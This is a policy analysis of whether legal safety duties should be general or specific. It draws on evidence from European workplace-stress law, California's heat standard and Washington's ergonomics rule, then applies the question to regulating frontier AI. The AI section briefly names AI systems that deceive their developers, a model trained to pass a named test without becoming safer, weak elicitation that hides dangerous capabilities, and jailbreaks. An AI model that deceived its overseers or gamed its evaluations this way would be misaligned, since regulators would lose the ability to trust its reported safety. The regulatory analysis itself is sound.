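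Employers reported on themselves. Where the law requires action on stress, an employer who tells an interviewer that there is no plan may be admitting a breach. Some of the difference between countries could therefore reflect how willing employers are to admit having no plan.

### Italy after its 2008 law

Italy has had a specific law on work-related stress for longer than most countries. In 2008 it explicitly required employers to assess and manage the risks of such stress. A national assessment and management method followed, and it is now the one Italian organisations use most. By 2014 employers had had several years to adapt, so Italy is a good place to look for effects beyond paperwork.

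Leka, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship Between Occupational Safety and Health Policy Principles, Organizational Action*, used the Italian data from the same two surveys, covering 1,656 establishments and 494 employees. They added a measure of how seriously employers take safety in general, based on five questions, such as whether top management discusses safety and whether line managers receive training.

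Employers who scored well on these questions were much more likely to have a stress plan, with a coefficient between 0.62 and 0.78. Having a plan was again associated with more job resources (0.02 to 0.24), but not with lower demands or less stress. More resources were not associated with less stress either. So the path to better health found across the countries with specific law did not appear in one of the most established examples.

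This null result may reflect the sample size, because 494 people is a small sample for detecting effects as weak as those in the larger study. The strong result is also limited, because it uses employers' answers averaged by industry and size, and eight industries and two size classes give at most 16 different values. Large organisations scored higher on both safety principles and stress plans, so the coefficient may partly reflect large organisations having more of every kind of procedure. The study also has no comparison country, so it cannot isolate the effect of the 2008 law.

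The timing of change in Italy is more suggestive. Earlier research that the Italian study cites found that employers' procedures for managing psychosocial risk improved strongly between 2009 and 2014, just after the law came in, and that the improvement slowed between 2014 and 2019. This pattern would fit a new duty that prompted employers to set up procedures and then had little further effect, but the economy or the national guidance could also explain it.

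### What employers reported in 2024

EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises* gives more recent figures, from interviews with 41,458 establishments in 30 countries between May and October 2024. In the EU, 76 per cent of establishments with at least five employees said they regularly carried out risk assessments, about the same share as in earlier waves. National shares ranged from 46 per cent in Luxembourg to 95 per cent in Spain.

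Stress plans are much less common than general risk assessments. *Mental Health at Work and Social Dialogue* (Curtarelli, 2026) puts the share of EU establishments with a stress plan at 29 per cent in 2014, 33 per cent in 2019 and 39 per cent in 2024. These figures cover only establishments with 20 or more employees, which tend to have more procedures than smaller ones. The gap between general risk assessments (76 per cent) and stress plans (39 per cent) is probably wider than these figures suggest.

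The increase in stress plans is hard to attribute to legislation. Several countries tightened their rules during the decade, but the Covid-19 pandemic also made stress a more familiar subject at work. Inspection does not explain the increase, since the share of establishments visited by the labour inspectorate in the previous three years fell from 49 per cent in 2014 to 40 per cent in 2024.

When EU-OSHA asked employers why they address health and safety, 87 per cent named fulfilling a legal obligation as a major reason. The next most common reasons were meeting employees' expectations and avoiding fines. This is good evidence that employers consider the law important, although some may have given the answer they thought a safety agency wanted. But it is weak evidence about specific duties, because the question covers all health and safety and the general duty is a legal obligation too. Denmark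 had the lowest share, at 68 per cent, and Sweden one of the highest, at 97 per cent, although both have detailed rules on psychosocial risk.

Among establishments that did not regularly assess risks, 80 per cent gave as a reason that the hazards were already known, and 78 per cent that there were no major problems. These employers may be right, particularly if they run small offices. But a general duty depends on the employer noticing the hazard, and an employer who sees no problem has little reason to investigate. A duty that names the hazard at least requires the employer to consider whether it is present.

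Psychosocial hazards seem especially easy to overlook. Only 3 per cent of establishments reported none of the general risk factors on EU-OSHA's list, such as prolonged sitting or heavy lifting, whereas 25 per cent reported none of the psychosocial ones. Naming the hazard in law doesn't guarantee employers will recognise it. In Italy, 47 per cent of establishments reported no psychosocial risk factors, the highest share in the EU, although the country's law had specifically covered them for 16 years. Italian employees' average stress score in the 2015 survey was 46.6 out of 100, only a little below the 35-country average of 49.1, so Italian workplaces seem unlikely to be unusually free of such pressures.

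In the survey, 87 per cent of EU workplaces had computers at fixed workstations, but only 43 per cent said that the risk assessments they made under a general duty covered the use of digital technologies. That share was 62 per cent in Spain and 24 per cent in France.

According to Curtarelli's figures, 70 per cent of employers said they had addressed psychosocial risks in the previous three years by letting employees take more decisions about how to do their jobs, and 46 per cent by reorganising work to reduce demands and pressure. Letting employees decide more adds a job resource and costs little, while reorganising work may require more staff or less output. This fits the finding that plans are associated with more resources but not with lower demands, and it suggests that employers tend to choose cheaper measures when they are free to do so. Still, 46 per cent is a sizeable minority, so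 the explanation that employers only offer training and counselling is too simple, unless many of these reorganisations were superficial.

### Paper compliance

Surveys cannot show whether an assessment was any good. EU-OSHA's *Strategies and legislation on psychosocial risks in six European countries* (2025) offers some evidence on this from Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia and Spain. It draws on documents and 40 interviews with officials, labour inspectors, employers' organisations, trade unions and experts. The interviewees know how the rules operate, but many have a stake in the answer, and they can't provide the comparison needed to show what the rules achieved.

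Spain shows how an employer can comply only on paper. It has no law devoted to psychosocial risk, and almost all its establishments say they regularly assess risks in general. Only 6 per cent rely mainly on their own staff to do so, the lowest share in the EU survey. Outside specialists can improve an assessment, and some countries require employers to use them. But interviewees said that smaller Spanish firms often treat psychosocial assessments as a formality. A consultant's report can satisfy the inspector without leading to any change in the work.

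More specific duties have not solved this. Austria has explicitly required psychosocial risk assessments since 2013 and has trained about 300 inspectors to oversee them, yet interviewees said that many smaller companies do not carry them out at all. Belgium has a detailed legal definition of psychosocial risk, but some interviewees found the rules too formalistic and complex for small firms. Estonian employers were unsure whether they had covered every relevant risk, because the list of psychosocial risks in their law is open-ended.

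Enforcement is weak in most of the six countries, mainly because they have too few inspectors. Denmark has one of the more promising methods. Its inspectors can talk to workers without managers present, and they use interview guides to ask how common a problem is, what the company has done about it and what the consequences have been. Inspectors learn more about actual working conditions this way than by reading an assessment. But Danish interviewees said that harassment and unclear demands were difficult to assess, and that fines were rare except in cases of violence.

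Some companies do change working conditions and check the results. *Preventing psychosocial risks in Europe* (Carta, Skubiejūtė and colleagues, 2026) describes nine initiatives, including one at Swedbank's Estonian branch. Managers there use an index from quarterly staff surveys to identify overloaded teams, redistribute work and follow up. The bank started this itself in 2018, outside any national programme. The researchers chose cases that were successful or innovative, so the example shows that a company can monitor workloads and act on the results, but not that a legal duty would make reluctant employers do the same.

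Effects on health are the hardest to establish. Estonia has not systematically evaluated its measures, and Austria lacks good national data even on assessments. Official disease records are little help. Estonia added illnesses caused by psychosocial risks to its list of occupational diseases in 2022 but recorded only one case in 2023, probably because it is difficult to prove that work caused a mental illness. EU-OSHA's six-country study warns that awareness campaigns can also increase the number of workers who report a risk in surveys. A successful law could therefore be followed by worse survey figures for several years.

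According to Agence Europe, supporters of the proposal now before the European Parliament want the compulsory psychosocial assessment to come with a concrete action plan, including steps to reduce overload and supervise working hours. Members of the Patriots for Europe group objected that new legislation could increase the burden on companies. The proposal usefully addresses job demands, which existing stress plans have not been shown to reduce. But unless the law also specifies how to measure workload, an inspector could confirm that a plan exists without knowing whether it has reduced anyone's workload.

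## Do specific duties reduce exposure and harm?

California's outdoor heat rule specifies what employers must provide and at what temperature, and researchers have compared deaths there before and after the rule with deaths in neighbouring states. After a heat wave killed four farmworkers in central California in the summer of 2005, the state issued emergency regulations that year and a permanent standard in 2006.

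According to Insurance Journal, the standard now requires employers to provide each worker with a quart (just under a litre) of cool drinking water an hour, and enough shade for everyone on a break once the temperature reaches 80°F (27°C). Above 95°F (35°C), employers in farming, construction and some other industries must also monitor their workers, remind them to drink and give them extra breaks. Other parts of the standard, such as the written plan and the training, are management-based.

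Most of this standard requires employers to supply things or take particular actions. The only measurement is the air temperature, which determines when the duties apply. Unlike the noise rules, which set a limit of 87 dB(A), the standard doesn't cap anyone's exposure. Thermometers are cheap and their readings are hard to dispute, but air temperature leaves out humidity and how hard people are working. The federal rule that OSHA proposed in 2024 would instead use the heat index, which accounts for humidity, according to Inside Climate News' *New Analysis Provides More Evidence That Heat Standards Save Lives*.

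### Heat deaths in California and its neighbours

In *California's Heat Standard And Heat-Related Deaths Among Outdoor Workers*, Dean and McCallum (2025) compared California with Arizona, Nevada and Oregon between 1999 and 2020. They identified more than 6,000 deaths in 126 counties, or about 300 a year. Besides deaths from heat exposure, they counted deaths in vehicle accidents connected with farming, construction and transport, because heat slows reactions and impairs judgement. Some of these accidents will have been unrelated to heat. Dean told Inside Climate News that an effective standard should still reduce such deaths relative to the other states.

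The three neighbours had no heat standard during those years. Outside California, heat at work fell under broader rules such as the General Duty Clause, according to Michigan Public's *A California study has lessons for efforts to protect workers from excessive heat*. The study therefore compares a state that added a specific duty with states that relied on general ones.

The result is relative to the trend in neighbouring states. Deaths in California increased on average after 2010, but they increased much faster in the neighbouring states, above all in Arizona. For example, if annual deaths rose from 100 to 120 in California and from 100 to 180 in the neighbouring states, California's figure would be a third lower than if it had followed its neighbours' trend, even though more people died there than before.

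Dean and McCallum used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than they would by chance alone, and estimated the change separately for three periods.

| Period | Heat standard | Enforcement | Deaths relative to neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–09 | First version | Little | No fall |
| 2010–14 | First version, with some clarifications | More inspections, citations and outreach | 33 per cent lower |
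| 2015–20 | Revised version | State settles lawsuits over weak enforcement in 2015 | 51 per cent lower |

Neither the 33 nor the 51 per cent estimate is statistically significant on its own, although a joint test of the years from 2010 to 2020 is. Safety+Health's *California heat standard revisions and enforcement prevented deaths* reports "at least 33% fewer worker deaths", but 33 per cent is the smaller of the two estimates, and the true effect could be smaller than that.

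It is also unclear whose deaths the study includes. By its count, California had about 100 a year from 2010 to 2020. *California Lessons for Federal & State Workplace Heat Rules*, from NRDC, an environmental group that supports such rules, covers nearly 500 fatal or catastrophic heat incidents in the state between 2005 and 2019 but gives only 70 heat deaths in total. Officials miss many heat deaths, and the vehicle accidents account for part of the gap.

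The larger figure may also include people who were not at work. *The Effect of Heat Standards on Deaths Related to Outdoor Work* (Dean and McCallum, January 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the data by cause of death and county, and mentions no check on whether the person was working. Maricopa County in Arizona, which includes Phoenix, had 233 of the deaths in 2020. If some of these people died at home or on the street, a rise in such deaths in Arizona would make California's standard look more effective than it was.

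### Wording and enforcement changed together

Deaths did not fall before 2010. In the January version, the estimated effect of the first standard over five years was 0.04 fewer deaths per 100,000 residents, with a p-value of 0.77. If the standard had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about three times in four. The first standard is a clear case of a specific duty with no measurable effect, though this doesn't prove that it was useless.

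There are two possible explanations. The first standard required water and shade, but inspectors sometimes found the water undrinkable, and critics said the wording let employers meet the rule without serving its purpose. The regulator, Cal/OSHA, was also short of money and staff and did little to enforce the standard.

In 2010 the state addressed both problems. According to Michigan Public, it clarified that the water had to be drinkable and free and that there had to be enough shade for everyone on a break. It also increased inspections and ran a campaign to tell workers about their rights. Dean concludes that "merely passing a heat standard is not enough", because deaths fell relative to the other states only after the enforcement campaign began.

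The 2015 revision might seem a better test of wording, because enforcement had already risen by then. It required employers to provide "fresh, pure, suitably cool" water, and shade once the temperature reached 80°F. (The earlier threshold was 82°F according to Dean and McCallum and 85°F according to Michigan Public.) It also added rules on monitoring workers and preparing for emergencies, and made ten-minute breaks every two hours compulsory in agriculture above 95°F.

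The January version estimates that this revision cut deaths by 43 per cent, or by 30 per cent in a model that allows for the weather. The journal version implies a smaller further reduction of 27 per cent, since its estimates put deaths 33 per cent below the neighbours' trend before 2015 and 51 per cent below it afterwards (0.49/0.67 = 0.73). This is consistent with clearer wording saving additional lives, but the estimates for both periods are too imprecise to establish it.

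Enforcement may also have changed in 2015. The United Farm Workers, a trade union, had sued Cal/OSHA in 2012 for failing to enforce the standard, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported a settlement in June 2015, the month after the revised standard took effect. The dates of the wording changes are uncertain. Dean and McCallum's January version places the clarifications on water and shade in 2015, while the Workers Compensation Research Institute (WCRI), as quoted by CLM, refers to substantial changes in 2010 and 2015.

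To separate the effect of a specific duty from that of enforcement, researchers would need a state that sent many more inspectors to look for heat hazards under a general duty alone. None of the four states did this during the study.

Newer laws may allow a different comparison. Five states have adopted outdoor heat standards since 2022, and they differ in how much they specify. Nevada's standard names the hazard but sets no temperature that triggers its requirements, and Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, has called it "much ado about little". In a few years, researchers may be able to compare Nevada with states that set a trigger temperature, but there is too little data so far.

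### Injuries on hot days

Deaths are so rare that estimates are unstable. Injuries are much more common, and Fomenko, McInerney and Negrusa studied them for the Workers Compensation Research Institute (WCRI, 2025). They used data from 2002 to 2022 on farming, construction and transport, and on clerical and professional work, which they did not expect heat to affect.

Safety+Health's *California's heat rule has helped curb injuries, workers' comp study shows* gives their estimates of how much the standard reduced injuries on hot days:

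- 24 to 27 per cent in agriculture
- 19 to 25 per cent in transport
- 15 to 17 per cent in construction.

Injuries also declined substantially after 2005 among clerical and professional workers, who mostly work indoors. The researchers think this general decline was probably due to reforms that California adopted in the early 2000s. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have overstated the heat standard's effect, and the reliability of the study's estimate depends heavily on how well it removes the influence of other causes.

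The pattern across temperatures is more persuasive, since the effect was strongest above 95°F, where the danger is greatest and the standard requires the most. A reform of the compensation system would be unlikely to reduce injuries mainly on the hottest days. The study also supports Dean and McCallum's decision to look beyond heatstroke. Earlier WCRI research found that illnesses such as heat exhaustion make up only 20 to 25 per cent of the injuries attributable to heat. The rest include accidents such as being struck by machinery.

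One California study finds no effect before 2010, and the other, from WCRI, finds an effect of the 2005 standard. These findings don't conflict, because the WCRI estimates cover the years up to 2022 and so include the period of stronger enforcement.

In another study, led by Harvard environmental health scientist Barrak Alahmad, states with heat standards had lower rates of heat-related injury than states without them. Alahmad told Michigan Public that researchers still have to work out which elements of the standards are most effective. The standards introduced requirements for water, shade, breaks, training and a written plan together, and nobody has yet measured the effect of each.

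### Washington's ergonomics rule

California had a specific duty for several years, with little enforcement and no visible effect. Employers in Washington State, however, appear to have responded to a specific duty that the state never enforced.

The rule concerned musculoskeletal disorders such as back strain, tendinitis and carpal tunnel syndrome, which led to more than 50,000 compensation claims a year, over 30 per cent of the state's total. *Ergonomics and Regulatory Politics* (Silverstein, 2007) recounts how the state's Department of Labor and Industries (L&I) first tried persuasion, with free training, guidelines and workplace visits. In the 1990s it also penalised employers under the general duty, but only 5 to 10 times a year.

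Washington's Department of Labor and Industries (L&I) surveyed about 5,000 employers in 1998, and 60 per cent reported no efforts to reduce the hazards that cause musculoskeletal disorders. Even among employers who knew that their workers had such disorders, 40 per cent reported none. In its *Permanent Rules* (2000), L&I explained that it had seldom used employers' general duty because the duty did not make clear which exposures they had to control, what measures they had to take, or how inspectors would judge compliance.

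Specific requirements seem to make citations much easier to issue. California issued more than 16,000 under its heat standard between January 2005 and May 2021, or about 1,000 a year. California has far more workers than Washington, and the hazards differ, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of a hundredfold or more. But not every citation concerns a dangerous working condition. According to NRDC's *Stronger California Heat Stress Rule Can Guide National Worker Protections*, over half were for failing to train workers effectively or to keep good training records.

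Washington's rule of May 2000 set two levels of threshold. A job was a "caution zone job" if it met any of fourteen numerical criteria, such as working with the hands above the head for more than two hours a day, or lifting more than 55 pounds (25 kg) more than ten times a day. Employers had to analyse these jobs and educate the workers who did them. A second set of criteria defined a hazard, for example more than four hours a day with the hands above the head. If a job met these criteria, the employer had to reduce exposure below the hazard level, or as close to it as was technologically and economically feasible.

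The rule prescribed a measurement and a level but no particular device, and it did not require a written ergonomics programme. Employers could also choose their own method and criteria if their hazard levels were as protective as those in widely used methods. This seems to have been a response to business groups, which had opposed any rule but wanted any that was adopted to be specific enough to follow and flexible enough to suit different workplaces.

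L&I first proposed to count gripping with a force of 6 pounds as a risk factor, but raised the threshold to 10 pounds because the evidence was stronger at higher forces.

The rule required large employers in 12 high-risk industries to analyse their jobs by July 2002 and reduce the hazards by July 2003. In March 2002 the governor postponed enforcement by two years. Voters repealed the rule in November 2003, by 53.5 to 46.5 per cent, before L&I had enforced it in any workplace. The Building Industry Association of Washington had raised $1.4 million for the repeal campaign, according to ISHN, and spent most of it on television advertising.

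### Employer surveys before and after the repeal

L&I's researchers repeated their employer survey in 2001, 2003 and 2005. *Impact of the Washington State ergonomics rule on worker exposures* (Foley and Silverstein, 2003) found that more large employers in high-hazard industries were taking steps against these disorders in 2001, a year after the state adopted the rule, than in 1998. But the time workers spent on 15 hazardous tasks had not changed. Stress laws in Europe have similarly produced plans without reducing job demands.

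Reuters Health reported that Foley and his colleagues also found fewer hazardous exposures in 2003 than in 1998 in the most dangerous industries, including housebuilding, concrete work, sawmills and nursing homes. After the repeal, exposures rose again and preventive efforts declined. The researchers concluded that reducing hazards was no longer a priority for employers "once the threat of enforcement was gone".

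This sequence is better evidence than a decline alone would be. Claims for musculoskeletal disorders had been falling slowly since the 1980s, so a further fall after 2000 might have meant little, but such a trend would not normally reverse just after a referendum.

The surveys still have weaknesses. L&I staff evaluated a rule that L&I had written, and they had no comparison state. Employers reported their own hazards, and until the repeal, those who expected inspections had a reason to understate them. The economy could also have affected the pace of work and the money available for new equipment.

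L&I prepared employers for the rule with hundreds of workshops, 26 demonstration projects and dozens of guides, so the improvement could have come from this advice rather than from the exposure thresholds. But exposures rose after the vote, even though the governor said that education and demonstration projects would continue, and Silverstein notes that L&I went back to using its general duty. This suggests that advice and a general duty did not adequately replace the specific rule, with its deadlines and the prospect of inspections. The general duty may have been weaker than usual in those years, because one employer argued in court that the voters had abolished it for ergonomics too. The state's Supreme Court rejected that argument in October 2006.

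It is harder to say whether the rule prevented injuries. *The Path from Survey Development to Knowledge Activism* reports that the Washington research found fewer related injuries as well as less exposure. According to Relias Media's *One-size-fits-all ergo rule put to the vote*, L&I had forecast that the rule would prevent 40 per cent of these injuries, cost employers $80.4 million a year and save about $340.7 million. The repeal made it impossible to test that forecast.

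The repeal also shows a political disadvantage of specific duties, which is that a detailed rule gives its opponents something definite to campaign against. In Washington, the general duty outlasted the detailed rule, and the ballot measure prevented L&I from adopting any similar rule for almost twenty years.

In 2023 the state legislature lifted this ban, but only for industries with claim rates at least twice the state average. L&I may adopt only one rule in any 12-month period, and none could take effect before July 2026. L&I chose airline ground crews first. Their claim rate is more than ten times the average, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington L&I Introduces Ergonomic Standards for Airline Ground Crew* (2024). In August 2026 the rule still had no effective date.

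In its *Ergonomic Rulemaking Framework* (2025), Washington's Department of Labor & Industries now prefers to set requirements for an industry's known hazards rather than "generic requirements" for identifying, assessing and controlling risk. Where the risk is already well understood, as with lifting patients in healthcare, employers might not have to assess it. The regulator has in effect done the assessment, and the employer only has to act on it. This is possible only where the regulator knows what causes the injuries and knows of a control that works.

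### What inspections achieve

Enforcement could explain much of the California result, so the general effect of inspections matters. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 publications from Europe and North America and pooled their results with those of older studies. Workers in inspected workplaces had a relative risk of injury of 0.75 compared with workers elsewhere (95 per cent interval 0.57 to 0.97). If 40 in every 1,000 workers were injured in uninspected workplaces, about 30 in every 1,000 would be injured in inspected ones, with a plausible range of 23 to 39.

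The risk of breaking safety rules was also lower in inspected workplaces, with a ratio of 0.68, but the interval of 0.45 to 1.01 just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Results for compensation claims were inconsistent. In the one randomised trial among the newer studies, inspected workplaces tended to have less sick leave for musculoskeletal disorders and more for psychological conditions, but neither difference was significant.

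Other reviews have found smaller or uncertain effects. According to Schubert and colleagues, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022) found that enforcement lowered the odds of an accident by only about 5 per cent over three years or more. A review of the construction industry, which relied on a single study, did not find enough evidence that inspections prevented injuries.

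The pooled estimate could be too high or too low. Inspectors tend to choose dangerous workplaces, and a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will often improve anyway, which can make inspections look more effective than they are. But employers may also comply without a visit after hearing that a neighbour was fined. David Michaels, a former head of OSHA, told Inside Climate News that this happened on many Californian farms. A study that compares inspected workplaces with uninspected ones misses that effect.

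Even a 25 per cent reduction would be comparable to the estimated effect of California's campaign, so stronger enforcement quite possibly accounted for most of that effect. But inspectors need a duty to enforce. An earlier review cited by Schubert and colleagues found that inspections focused on particular hazards protect workers better than broad ones. A specific duty makes a focused inspection easier because the inspector already knows what to look for, although a regulator could also run a focused campaign under a general duty.

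A better test would compare the change after an inspection in injuries that a specific standard addresses with the change in injuries that no standard addresses. If specificity matters, the first group should fall more. Some studies record the two groups separately, but Schubert and colleagues combine them in their overall estimate.

Inspections also depend on having enough inspectors. In September 2025, 71 of Cal/OSHA's 280 field inspector posts were vacant, and Garrett Brown, a retired inspector, warned that this was undermining the gains made since 2010. If enforcement made the heat standard effective, the same standard may protect fewer workers in the future.

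None of the newer studies that Schubert and colleagues reviewed covered occupational diseases. Research on inspections therefore offers little guidance on hazards such as noise or benzene, where harm can appear many years after exposure. Injury statistics for such hazards come too late to show regulators whether the duty is working, so they have to rely on measurements of exposure.

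## What are the arguments for keeping an AI duty general, and for making it specific?

Decades of research have linked exposure to noise or benzene to harm. Researchers have studied the dangers of frontier AI for a much shorter time, so legislators know less about what to measure and what level is too high. Supporters of a general duty conclude that the law should leave these questions to the companies for now. Supporters of a specific duty reply that the companies would then decide how much danger other people must accept.

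### The costs of writing and applying a rule

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires in advance, as with a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. A court or regulator works out the details of a standard after someone has acted, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A specific duty is closer to a rule, and a general duty is closer to a standard.

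*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the effort that rules and standards require. A rule usually takes more effort to write, because lawmakers have to work out beforehand what people should do. A standard takes less, but people have to work out what it means whenever they act, and so does the court or regulator that judges them. Rules therefore save effort overall when the conduct they govern is frequent.

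Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 each time. After n uses, the rule has cost 100 + n and the standard 10 + 5n, so the rule is cheaper overall from the 23rd use onwards. The same reasoning explains why traffic law, which applies to millions of drivers, is full of rules.

Duties on frontier AI apply to very few companies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. If each company counts as one use, the standard costs less than the rule even with 15 companies, at 85 compared with 115.

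But each company assesses its risks repeatedly. The code requires a full assessment at least before each model goes on the market, with lighter tests along the way. If ten companies each made three full assessments a year, the rule would be used 30 times a year and would break even in nine months. If five companies each made two, it would take two years and three months.

This matters because rules about AI go out of date. The code's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years. If each review meant rewriting the rule at full cost, the rule would be worth having for the ten companies (over two years, a cost of 160 with the rule against 310 without it) but not for the five (120 against 110). So whether the rule is worth having depends on how many assessments the companies make before it needs replacing, which the small number of companies doesn't settle.

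The example includes only the costs of running the law. Kaplow also considers how the law affects behavior. People are more likely to comply if they can easily find out what the law requires, which favors precise rules. But a precise rule may cover harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. For frontier AI, these effects probably matter more than the cost of drafting, since the release of one dangerous model could do far more damage than any rule costs to write.

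Standards also give companies a reason to exaggerate what safeguards would cost. The law may require only what is reasonable given the cost, as British workplace law often does, and a developer knows that cost better than the regulator does. A fixed rule removes this incentive, but it will sometimes be too strict for a company whose costs really are high.

### Covering the company instead of the model

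Several laws and bills on frontier AI use training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, to decide which models to cover. This rule is already outdated. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models above 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million in compute to train.

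Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that such thresholds are a poor guide to danger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when given more time. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. The EU threshold has the opposite fault of being too broad. According to the code's drafters, hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier.

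Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or the parts of a training run that a company has to repeat after a failure. Each question has several defensible answers, and a company near the threshold would prefer an answer that kept it below the threshold.

They propose that the law should instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They count five to ten frontier firms in the United States. Financial regulation often works this way, because risky financial products change too quickly for the law to list them. This approach also covers risks that aren't tied to any single model, such as the theft of secret algorithms or sabotage by an employee.

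Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of compute thresholds is about which companies the law should cover, and they say their proposal is compatible with strict or lenient requirements. A legislature could use spending to identify the companies and then require each one to run a named test on every new model. The criticism is therefore a weaker argument against specific duties than it first appears.

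A spending threshold could still miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a powerful model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that automated research might reduce the computing needed for training, which would reduce the spending too. For now this gap in coverage is small, because frontier systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept that the law would still need some requirements about the models themselves, because good company procedures don't reveal what a model can do.

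### Planning, acting and results

A legislator can choose a middle option between prescribing a safeguard and leaving everything open: a management-based duty, which applies when a company plans. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compare such duties with rules about a company's actions or results. They find that duties to plan can work well where companies differ a lot and their results are hard to monitor.

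Food safety is one of their examples. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry firms to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where they could control those hazards, and set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. The firm chooses each limit but must then keep to it, record its checks and correct any failure. Inspectors can read the records and take their own samples. A firm that ships contaminated food breaks the law even if its plan looked good.

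Frontier AI clearly fits one of the two conditions. The worst harms would be rare and possibly irreversible, so regulators can't wait for them to happen and then count them. It fits the other condition less well, because the 5 to 15 companies build broadly similar models. There are some important differences, such as that a company that publishes its model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) can't monitor users as closely as one that keeps the model on its own servers. But a regulator could plausibly write requirements for so few companies, with exceptions where needed. Food inspectors can also fall back on a laboratory test. The closest equivalent for AI is a model evaluation, but what a good result proves is less certain.

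Coglianese and Lazer see several advantages in letting companies plan. Managers know the most about their own risks, and they may follow rules they wrote themselves more willingly than rules from a government. In the European evidence on workplace stress, however, employers who were free to choose tended to pick the cheaper measures. Coglianese and Lazer also acknowledge that it is often unclear what counts as good management. This is a serious problem if the regulator can judge only the company's management.

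Under the EU code, which partly resembles the food rules, each developer writes a safety framework, including its own criteria for acceptable risk, and commits to following it. A regulator can check whether the developer followed its framework more easily than whether the criteria were strict enough.

### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues make the most developed argument for a general duty on AI companies. They would start with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to "an acceptable level", and make the law more rule-based as good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise.

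This proposal still depends on regulators with wide powers to obtain information from companies and correct bad practice. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before releasing it. Independent experts would test the models and audit the companies. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that some regulators could work permanently in the developers' offices.

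Schuett and colleagues want policymakers to ask how specific each requirement can be, and then whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details.

| How specific can the requirement be? | Who should specify it? |
|---|---|
| How well do people understand the risks? | Who has the expertise and information? |
| Is it clear what behaviour would reduce them? | How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that? |
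| How important is legal certainty? | Whose incentives fit the purpose of the law? |
| How well do the companies' incentives fit the purpose of the law? | Can the body that delegates the task oversee the one that does it? |

Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices, with very different results. They conclude that requirements for model evaluations should stay general for now, even in voluntary standards. The main difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do, for instance by giving it tools or training it further. A weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. The best technique varies between models, and a developer's own staff usually know it best. A law could therefore require "adequate" testing, or name the types of capability to test and require outside involvement, but should not yet prescribe a detailed procedure.

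Reporting duties, by contrast, can already be quite specific. Governments know fairly well what information they need, and many developers already publish summaries of their models in a common form. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information, so a vague duty to be open would probably elicit little of it.

The two recommendations are hard to separate in practice. If the law requires developers to report their test results but lets them choose the tests, two companies can report figures that no one can compare. Employers' noise readings would have the same problem if the law didn't say where to hold the meter. A reporting duty could still make companies describe how they tested, which would help regulators learn which methods to require.

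Schuett and colleagues give two examples of what can go wrong with early rules. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants, which were burdensome and didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident. From the 1990s the regulators moved towards principles. They had an advantage that AI regulators lack, because the military had developed the technology and the government initially knew more about it than industry did. The other example is Volkswagen, which designed diesel cars to pass emissions tests while polluting far more on the road. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on a named test without making it safer. But Volkswagen's cheating was discovered because people measured the same pollutants on the road and compared the figures. Wrongdoing would have been harder to show if the only duty had been to keep emissions reasonable.

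### The seven assumptions in 2026

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on seven assumptions and say that a more rule-based approach might be better if any of them is contested. Two years later, some of these assumptions look better supported than others.

Assumption A is that people understand the risks of frontier AI poorly and that the risks change fast. This still seems right about how large the risks are, but there is more agreement about what they are. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are wary of detailed regulation, list large-scale cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that deceive their developers. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), an outline by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants much stricter rules, similarly lists cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI. A legislature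 could so name these hazards now, even if it isn't ready to set a level for each.

Assumption B is that many safety practices are new and unproven. The EU code likewise calls the search for the most effective methods "an evolving challenge". Even ARI, which would require testing before every release, doesn't specify which tests. The assumption still holds for many practices, but a legislature can check it for each practice instead of using it to justify keeping everything general.

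According to assumption C, developers are best placed to invent better safety practices. They have the models, the money and many of the leading researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire such people too, including from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but developers probably still have the advantage. This is a good reason not to prescribe particular safeguards, but a much weaker reason not to prescribe a result, because a company that must reach a given level of safety still has a strong incentive to find a cheaper way to do it. Schuett and colleagues themselves suggest something similar for preventing misuse, where a standards body could require a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

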